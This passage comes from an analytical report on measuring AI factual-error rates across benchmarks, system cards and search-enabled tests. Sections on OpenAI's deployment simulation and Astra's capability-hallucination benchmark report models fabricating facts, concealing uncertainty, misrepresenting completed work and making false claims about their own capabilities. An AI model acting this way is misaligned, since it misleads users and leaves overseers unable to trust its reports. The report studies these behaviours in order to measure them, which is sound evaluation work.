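|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |
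| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | Just above 0 |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 43 |

GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5 came entirely from knowledge. It answered 18 more questions per 100 correctly and 12 fewer incorrectly, and it abstained less often. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy but third for net score (correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions), behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was at most 56%, so it answered at most about 23% of the questions incorrectly.

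Anthropic's models changed in a similar way. Fable 5.1 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as Opus 4.1, but it guessed more often when it did not know the answer. It was wrong on 24% of all questions. If it had guessed wrong at Opus 4.1's rate, 48% of the time when it did not know, it would have been wrong on about 16%.

The two measures therefore rank these Anthropic models in opposite orders. Fable 5.1 has a lower wrong-answer share than Opus 4.1 (24% against 31%) because it answers correctly far more often, but its conditional rate is higher (73% against 48%).

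OpenAI's models began to guess less with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Astra had the best net score, 44, at high effort. Its accuracy was outside the top three, which puts it at about 65% or lower. It was therefore wrong on at most 21% of all questions, and its conditional rate was at most 60%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Astra scored one point lower at the next effort level up, so extra reasoning did not help.

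The timing only loosely supports the idea that scoring rules shape models' behaviour. By April 2026 Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience one of the ten tests in its general Intelligence Index, so a widely watched ranking penalised wrong answers. GPT-5.5 came out that month and still guessed on most questions it couldn't answer correctly. Astra guessed less five months later, but OpenAI could have had many other reasons for the change.

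### The October 2026 revision

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and called the result version 1.1. Most models score lower on this version, although the models have not changed.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 150 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 150. If the tester then deletes 200 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, its wrong-answer share rises from 15% to about 19%, and its net score drops from 55 to about 44. The conditional rate (wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions) stays at 50% because it excludes correct answers. A chart that joined the other three scores across the two versions would therefore show a false decline or hide part of a real improvement.

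As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. It is wrong on about 12% of all questions (79 − 67), so its conditional rate is about 57% (12 of the 21% it does not answer correctly). At the two effort levels below maximum, it is wrong on about 13% of all questions. These runs use a fallback setting, so another model may have answered some questions that Fable 5.2 declined.

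Fable 5.2 scored higher on the new version, which removed easy questions, than Fable 5.1 did on the old one. Removing easy questions should lower scores, so the new model almost certainly knows more, although the size of the gain is uncertain.

Leaked questions are another possible explanation for high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes a small share of the test's questions (600 at launch), and a developer could train on them. If many developers had done so, models would score better on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower.

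### What does caution cost?

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest conditional rates on version 1.1, at about 4%. This is a reversal for Google. When Jackson and colleagues announced the test in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates.

The leaderboard's summary doesn't give the accuracy of the two Gemini models, but its other figures imply that neither is above about 65%. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a conditional rate of 4%, a model with accuracy A% answers 0.04 × (100 − A)% of questions wrong. Its net score is A minus that amount, so a score of 64 or less means A is at most about 65.

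At that limit, a Gemini 4 model would answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly and 1 or 2 incorrectly, and leave about 33 without a full answer. Fable 5.2 answers 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly. The Gemini models therefore give at least 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions, and probably about 8 to 11 fewer wrong ones.

Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each error loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If each error loses three points, the penalty for t = 0.75, its score falls to 79 − 36 = 43, and a Gemini 4 model would outscore it with any accuracy above about 49%. A person collecting ideas to check later might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone looking up a drug dose without checking it should prefer the model that abstains.

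Caution may explain only part of the gap in right answers. The Gemini models presumably could not have answered some of the questions on which they abstained. When GPT-5-mini was forced to guess, it gained only about 6 right answers from 62 extra attempts. Instructing the Gemini models to guess would show how many right answers they lose by abstaining.

A model that knows very little can also have a low conditional rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues use a question in Māori to explain why a low rate can be easier for a small model to achieve. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

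### No search and little room to hedge

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search, but many people use chatbots that often search. On this benchmark, a model that would have looked up the NumPy version has to recall it or abstain. The rates above therefore describe memory, not the error rate of a chatbot with search.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge to search well. In their example, a model asked about "MCP" should recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, rather than search for "Multi Client Persistence". Kalai and colleagues add that a model again has an incentive to guess whenever a search fails to settle the question.

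Hedging is a harder problem for the test. In conversation, a model can write that a date was probably 1962 but that the user should check. On AA-Omniscience it is told to give "JUST the answer", with no explanation, which leaves little room for such a warning. A reply counts as an abstention if the model says outright that it doesn't know and then names some candidates. But there is no separate grade for a tentative wrong answer, so if 1962 is wrong, "probably 1962" would most likely count the same as "1962". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests and would like future ones to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

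The objection about hedging has limited force here because the prompt explicitly invites the model to say it doesn't know. GPT-5.5 still answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. The questions' difficulty is a better reason not to apply that figure to everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wrote them for experts and warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder questions.

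## Have error rates fallen on prompts from real users?

Error rates have fallen in OpenAI's own tests. Since August 2025 the company has published results on prompts from ChatGPT conversations, and the newer model made fewer factual errors in nearly every comparison. The size of the fall is much less certain, because OpenAI kept changing the prompts, the baseline models and the way it counted errors. In 2026 it also switched to deliberately difficult prompts, and it warns that error rates on those do not represent normal use.

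### ChatGPT traffic in August 2025

The test in the GPT-5 card comes closest to everyday use. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, had four models answer them with web search on, and used a model grader to look for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | False claims (% of claims) | Responses with a major false claim (%) | Correct claims per response |
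|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major false claim than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer than o3. Even with search, o3 did no better than GPT-4o. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is far larger than on SimpleQA, where the share of wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%.

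These figures give a rough estimate of the number of false claims in an average response. GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and 12.9% of its claims were false, so it made about one false claim per response (6.8 / 0.871 × 0.129). The same calculation gives 1.1 for o3, 0.6 for gpt-5-main and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking. Part of gpt-5-main's improvement came from making fewer claims, since its correct claims per response also fell. The trade-off was much better for gpt-5-thinking, which made about 0.8 fewer false claims per response than o3 and only half a correct claim fewer.

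The 4.8% figure for gpt-5-thinking excludes minor errors, so it does not mean that 95% of its responses were error-free. If errors were independent, with 4.5% of claims false and about 7.5 claims per response, roughly 29% of responses would contain an error of some kind. Errors cluster, so the real share was probably lower, but OpenAI did not report it.

Most ChatGPT users did not get gpt-5-thinking for most questions either. A router chose the model for each request, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, answered the majority. A typical user's error rate on this test would therefore have been nearer 11.6% than 4.8%.

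The reliability of these percentages depends on the grader, which agreed with human judges on 75% of claims. The judges saw only claims that the grader had extracted, so the check can't reveal any that it missed. Disagreement on 25% of claims is also high when the grader marks only 5% to 13% as false, unless OpenAI picked unusually doubtful claims for the check. And a grader that searches the web could accept an error if it relies on the same bad page as the tested model.

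The absolute rates are therefore soft, but grading noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 4.8% against 22.0%.

### A second run in December 2025

OpenAI again used representative prompts to test GPT-5.2. In the system card, it concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. In the launch announcement, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI ran the announcement's test with maximum reasoning effort and search turned on, and it noted that the models that detected the errors could make errors themselves.

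The underlying figures show how both descriptions could be fair. The news site Aigazine gives the card's claim-level and response-level rates for three models. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), repeats higher averages that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation, and adds that GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing. The most likely explanation is that Aigazine's figures are for models with search and Mashable's are for models without it.

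| Model | False claims (%) | Responses with a major false claim (%) | Average rate reported by Mashable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 7.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8 | 5.8 | 10.9 |

Measured per response, GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer major errors than GPT-5.1, or 3 fewer per 100 responses. It made only about a fifth fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on this measure. In Mashable's figures, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5, so the models' ranking depends on the setting.

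GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI called gpt-5-thinking in August, appears in both runs. Between August and December, its claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI may have tested a slightly newer version, since its comparison figures generally come from the latest one, but a change in the test is a far better explanation for rates that moved in opposite directions.

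If responses still averaged about 7.5 claims, a claim-level error rate of 1.1% would mean about 0.08 false claims per response. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, nearly every false claim would have to be major and the only false claim in its response. This suggests that either the grader counted far fewer minor errors than in August, or it divided the responses into many more claims.

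GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 when the two were tested side by side, although its card reports a higher error rate (5.8%) than GPT-5's card does (4.8%).

### Three sets of difficult prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March for a fast model meant for everyday chat, has no section on hallucinations, which leaves a gap in the series. When OpenAI resumed reporting on hallucinations, it had switched from representative prompts to difficult ones.

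OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets:

- The factuality-heavy set represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. It would leave out a request to reword an email, for example.
- The user-flagged set consists of conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error.
- The high-stakes set contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

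The response-level measure also changed. In 2025 OpenAI had counted responses with a major error, and now it counted those with any factual error.

OpenAI says it chose these sets to show where a model is most likely to hallucinate and to give researchers a sensitive measure of change over time. It says they do not measure "overall production prevalence or average user experience", where "production" means live use. If a model made an error in 30% of its responses to one of these sets, it would not follow that 30% of ordinary ChatGPT replies contain one. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on user-flagged conversations to be "much higher" than the true rates in production.

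OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, in April 2026. On user-flagged conversations, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI probably meant that the share of false claims fell by 23%. The share of correct claims could have risen by 23% only if no more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 81% × 1.23 is about 100%, which is possible on such a hard set.

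OpenAI says the share of responses containing an error changed little because GPT-5.5 makes more claims. As an invented example, suppose the older model makes 10 claims per response and 10% are false. If errors are independent, 65% of its responses contain at least one. Cutting the share of false claims by 23%, to 7.7%, would lower this to 55% if the number of claims stayed the same. But if the newer model makes about 12.5 claims per response, 63% of its responses would contain an error. That is a relative drop of only 3%, although users would get more correct information for each error.

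GPT-5.5 Instant followed in May and became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI found significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, particularly on high-stakes prompts, where Heise's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* puts the reduction at around 52%.

In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, on user-flagged conversations and found that it made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, the company released updated versions of Sol and the smaller Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports that Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. Luna cut them by more than 60% on high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the other two sets.

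The July baseline was GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, while the August baseline was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI deploys at low reasoning effort. The August Sol was also a different version from July's, so the difference between the two results does not mean that Sol became that much more accurate in a month. The August comparison is the relevant one for people who used ChatGPT's default model, because these models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. But the 60% applied to Plus and Pro subscribers, who got Sol. Free users got a different default, apparently Luna, with smaller gains on everything except high-stakes questions.

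Shorter answers may account for some of the August improvement. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, Sol's responses averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Shorter answers tend to contain fewer claims, which by itself lowers the response-level rate. However, Sol's answers were slightly longer on a harder version of the test for clinicians. OpenAI also does not say whether its 60% figure refers to claims or responses.

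In September, GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. This matters for ordinary users because OpenAI said in August that the lowest settings accounted for the vast majority of usage.

### How user-flagged prompts can exaggerate progress

A test set built from an older model's failures favours newer models, even if they are no better. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of all conversations, but not always in the same ones. A tester collects 100 conversations in which users caught the older model making an error, then runs both models on them. The older model makes an error in only 60, because some of its original errors were due to chance, and the newer model makes an error in 30. The tester would report a 50% reduction, although the two models are equally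 reliable across all conversations.

The size of this bias in OpenAI's figures depends on which models produced the flagged errors, and the cards identify them only as "prior models". The bias would be small if most of the conversations came from models older than both models being compared. The factuality-heavy and high-stakes sets are less exposed to it, and the August Sol achieved roughly the same reduction on those sets as on the flagged conversations. This is good evidence that selection does not explain most of its improvement.

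In July, OpenAI added a second measure to the user-flagged test: the share of conversations in which a model repeats the specific error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported error significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but its total errors fell only slightly, so it avoided many of the known errors while making others in the same conversations. A user who retried an old failure would therefore have overestimated the overall improvement.

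The set also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a model could improve on it while making subtler mistakes as often as before.

### Why the reductions do not add up to a trend

The table collects the main comparisons in which OpenAI published a figure or a verdict.

| Date | New model | Baseline | Prompts | Reported change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Representative | 78% fewer responses with a major error |
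| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT queries | 30% fewer responses with errors |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | About 52% fewer hallucinations |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | "Slightly fewer" errors |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three difficult sets | About 60% lower error rates |
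| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | "Substantially fewer" errors |

These reductions can't be combined to estimate how often the August 2026 version of Sol made an error. Applying cuts of 78%, 30%, 3% and 60% to o3's 22.0% gives 1.3%, but that assumes each cut was measured against the previous model in the sequence. The 30% is relative to GPT-5.1, which had a higher response-level rate than GPT-5. None of the cuts compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. The 60% is relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, while the 3% describes the reasoning version of GPT-5.5.

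The percentages also measure different things. A reduction in major errors on representative prompts may differ from the reduction in all errors on difficult prompts, because a model may improve more on hard questions than on easy ones, or the reverse. Reasoning effort ranged from the maximum in December 2025 to the low settings of the Instant models. GPT-5 Thinking was evaluated on two versions of the test, and its results differed by more than most of the improvements in the table.

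The figures are better evidence that error rates fell than of how much they fell. Every row in the table favours the newer model, and OpenAI ran both models on the same test each time. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5 in the December figures. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see the prompts, which come from private conversations, or if OpenAI ran one fixed set on every model from GPT-4o to Astra. A chart of those results would be more informative than all the separate percentage cuts together.

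### Simulating live use

OpenAI's "deployment simulation" method comes closer to measuring how often something happens in live use. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses another model to label the result. The sample for GPT-5.6 Sol came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded conversations with images or other media. For prohibited content, the method produces estimates as precise as 8.6 harassment policy violations per 100,000 turns.

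OpenAI has used this method to count "fabricated facts", as one of several kinds of deceptive behaviour, but not factual errors in general. In April 2026 an early form of the test suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives. That is plausible, because a correct detail about a person can look invented once the person's name has been removed from the prompt.

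For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low but said its judge was less precise for this category. It also found that concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and that cases where the model misrepresented what work it had completed fell by about 30%. The judge looks for such behaviour in the model's written reasoning, so it would probably miss an ordinary hallucination, where nothing in the reasoning indicates that the claim is false. The rate of factual error could therefore be much higher than the reported rate of fabricated facts.

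When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with the model's actual behaviour in ChatGPT, the simulated and actual rates of these deceptive behaviours typically differed by a factor of 1.5. The simulation is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Confirming a 10% improvement requires comparing two simulations directly, which is how OpenAI uses the method.

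### The changing figure on Astra's launch page

The most widely seen hallucination figure of September 2026 probably measured false claims a model made about its own capabilities, not about the world. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, includes a table in which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark is listed under "Alignment", beside tests of whether a model respects restrictions. The announcement's text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities. It also says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, the figure in the table almost certainly comes from that evaluation.

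Errors of this kind matter to users. A model might promise to keep working after the conversation ends, when it can't, or answer as if it had searched the web when the search tool was broken. But a model could stop making such claims and still get facts wrong, such as the year of a treaty, so the 4.2% doesn't belong in the same series as the error rates on ChatGPT prompts.

The figure also changed twice within about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. On 3 September, the page showed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol until at least 3:11 p.m. Eastern time. By 5:20 p.m. it showed 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original numbers by the following evening. While the changed numbers were up, Sol's rate was almost five times Astra's, instead of about three times.

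OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the tools around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed so close to a launch. He wanted companies to say what had changed in a test whenever they revise a result.

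Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said the Astra system card gave "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and did not even state the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise. With 500 items, the change would be from 21 errors to 10, which two runs of the same model could occasionally produce by chance. With 10,000 items, it would be from 420 to 200, which chance could not plausibly explain. Sol's rate fell and rose at the same times as Astra's, which suggests that the test's set-up changed, but OpenAI did not say how.

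## How much does web search reduce errors, and which errors remain?

Search removes most errors when a web page gives the answer directly, but fewer when the model has to find a detail inside a long document. On OpenAI's biography test, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false without search and 1.0% with it. On a much harder test of answers with citations in law, research, medicine and coding, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's error rate to about 30%. In many of the remaining errors, the model cites a real source that does not support its claim.

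### Where errors enter a search

Suppose a user in Glasgow asks a chatbot whether she needs photo ID to vote in a council election. She doesn't, although she would need it in a UK general election. The model can go wrong at each step of the search:

1. It decides whether to search. If it treats the question as one it already knows, it may answer from memory with the general-election rule.
2. It writes a query. "UK voter ID rules" leaves out both Scotland and council elections, so the right page may not appear in the results.
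3. It chooses pages. It may pick an old news story or a forum post over the official guidance.
4. It reads them. The search tool may return only a short extract or fail to open a PDF, so the sentence about Scottish elections never reaches the model.
5. It states claims. It may misread the page, or add a detail from memory, such as a list of accepted documents that the page doesn't contain.
6. It attaches citations. If it puts a link to the official guidance next to the added detail, the detail looks as if someone has checked it.

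The first four errors leave the model with missing or unsuitable material, while the last two can happen even when it has the right page. A test that marks only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it doesn't detect a bad citation if the answer is correct.

### The same models with and without search

Web search helps most on short questions. In OpenAI's August 2025 run, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can reach 95% with search. That 95% is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty. The test suits search unusually well, because its question writers had to link a web page supporting each answer.

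The GPT-5 card has the cleanest comparison for long answers, since OpenAI ran the same tests with browsing on and off. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. The table gives the percentage of false claims OpenAI measured without and with browsing.

| Model | Concepts: off | On | Objects: off | On | Biographies: off | On |
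|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | – | 1.1 | – | 5.6 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 6.9 | – |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |

Search helped most where the models were least accurate without it. On biographies, it cut o4-mini's error rate from 38% to 5% and o3's from 24% to 6%. Error rates without search were much lower on concepts, where o4-mini made slightly more false claims with search than without it.

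The choice of model mattered at least as much as search. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer false claims without web access than o3 did with it. But when neither had web access, gpt-5-main did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on biographies and about the same on the other two sets.

Even without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini matched the full-size model's claim-level error rate on biographies, although it answered less than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. It probably left out details it would have got wrong. A claim-level rate doesn't penalise omissions, so it can't show which model's biographies were more informative.

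If a biography makes 30 claims and errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one false claim is 68% at an error rate of 3.7% per claim and 26% at 1.0%. Both chances would be lower if errors tended to cluster in the same biographies.

The 1% error rate may not hold in everyday use, for two reasons. The grader also searched the web, so it could have missed errors that the model took from the same unreliable pages. This would understate the error rate more with browsing than without. The test topics were also well documented. On ChatGPT traffic, where users choose the topics, OpenAI found that 12.7% of o3's claims were false with browsing on, more than twice o3's rate on any of these three test sets.

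### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard, published in February 2026, to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Half of the research questions are based on papers with 5 to 30 citations. In one medical question, the model has to explain how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer and give examples of their targets. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

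In law, research and medicine, a model grader extracts claims that come with a citation, then looks for each source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It gives two verdicts:

- A reference failure means that the source does not exist or is not the work the model described.
- A content failure means that the source does not support the claim.

Either one makes the claim a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A grader given only a search-result extract could easily miss the error.

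Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks for packages, functions or settings that don't exist. A response with even one of these counts as a hallucination. The coding column below therefore shows the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination, while the other three show the percentage of claims that are hallucinated. The average is the one Fan and colleagues report.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
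|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |

The effect of search varied by model and field, which the average doesn't show. For Opus 4.5, nearly all of the gain came from research and medicine. Its rate fell by 12 points in law and rose by 3 in coding. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding but made no clear difference in law. Changes of two or three points may be noise. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate in law didn't rise or fall consistently with reasoning effort. It was 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high.

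Without the coding column, the average includes only claim-level rates. With web search, it falls from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. The paper's introduction gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, but its results table shows a rate that low only for Opus 4.5.

### Invented sources and misused ones

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures separately. Subtracting these from all hallucinations leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them. The table shows the result as rounded percentages of the claims checked.

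| Model | Source missing or wrong | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6 | 46 | 47 |

Search removed about four-fifths of the missing or wrong sources for both models. This is expected, because a model that has just retrieved a page can copy its title and address instead of reconstructing them from memory. A separate test of literature reviews is consistent with this. GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

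The models differed much more in how well they used real sources. With search, the share of all claims that cited a real source that didn't support them halved for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. However, more of GPT-5.2's sources were real, so among its claims with real sources, the proportion that failed the content check fell from about two-thirds to half.

Part of the problem lies in the search tools. Fan and colleagues say the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model might therefore retrieve only a paper's title and a short extract, then fill in the findings from its training. Fan and colleagues think the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude likely arose because GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. If so, better document reading could remove many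 of these errors without any change to the models' training.

The decision to search may also go wrong most often on subjects that a model knows only slightly. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either real but obscure or made up, and the models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the real works appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. If similar familiarity affects the decision to search, models may skip searches they need.

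In the three domains with citations, error rates rose later in the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. Earlier answers remain in the model's input, so one error can lead to more. In coding, the error rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower. Tests that ask one question at a time can't detect either trend.

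### What the 30% does and does not measure

If a model makes a true statement about a drug but cites a guideline that doesn't contain it, the claim counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. Counting this way makes sense for a lawyer or researcher who has to rely on the citation, but someone who only wants to know whether the claims are true would find fewer errors.

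The grading is also less certain for content than for references. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The model grader agreed with their consensus on 97% of references but only 88% of content verdicts. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, so some judgements are difficult for people too. An error rate near 30% could easily be off by several points, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the fall from 84% to 30% in research.

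Both models date from late 2025, so the results reflect search about a year before the frontier models of December 2026. The results also cover only two developers. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their grader could not open the links Gemini returned.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated answers that Google shows above many search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test these overviews on SimpleQA. Oumi entered each question into Google Search and recorded the overview and its links. It then used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview contained the right answer, and its own detection model to check each claim against the cited passages.

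Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. In the second run, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. The other correct overviews, about 52% of the total, contained at least one unsupported claim.

The 91% is encouraging, given that Kalai and colleagues found the same month that Gemini 3 Pro got 28% of SimpleQA questions wrong when answering from memory. The comparison is rough because the overviews may have used a different version of Gemini.

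Google's AI Overviews were more often correct when Oumi repeated its test in February, but users were less likely to be able to confirm everything in an overview by following its links. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%.

The support figures probably understate how well the citations support the claims. Oumi compared each claim only with the passage a citation linked to and the page's title and address. A sentence elsewhere on the same page could have supported the claim, and Google may have given Gemini text that the links did not show. The stricter measure, the share of overviews with full support, also depends on length. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, that share could fall even if each claim were as well supported as before.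 Oumi also reports that the citations supported 67% of individual claims, a figure that is less sensitive to length.

Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. One objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers. Faults in about 3% of the questions could account for up to a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, but they could still explain some.

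Google's other objection, that people don't usually search for such things, is stronger because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult. Some news reports multiplied the 9% by Google's search volume to get millions of wrong answers per hour, but that calculation is valid only if ordinary searches are equally hard. Many searches are for a shop's opening hours or a celebrity's age, and the test doesn't measure how often AI Overviews get those wrong.

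Among 5,380 sources that Google cited, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. Posts on either site can be hard to verify. Google cited Facebook in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, a gap too small to show that citing Facebook caused errors.

### News answers

The largest study of news answers used human judges. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published in October, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They worked in 14 languages. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

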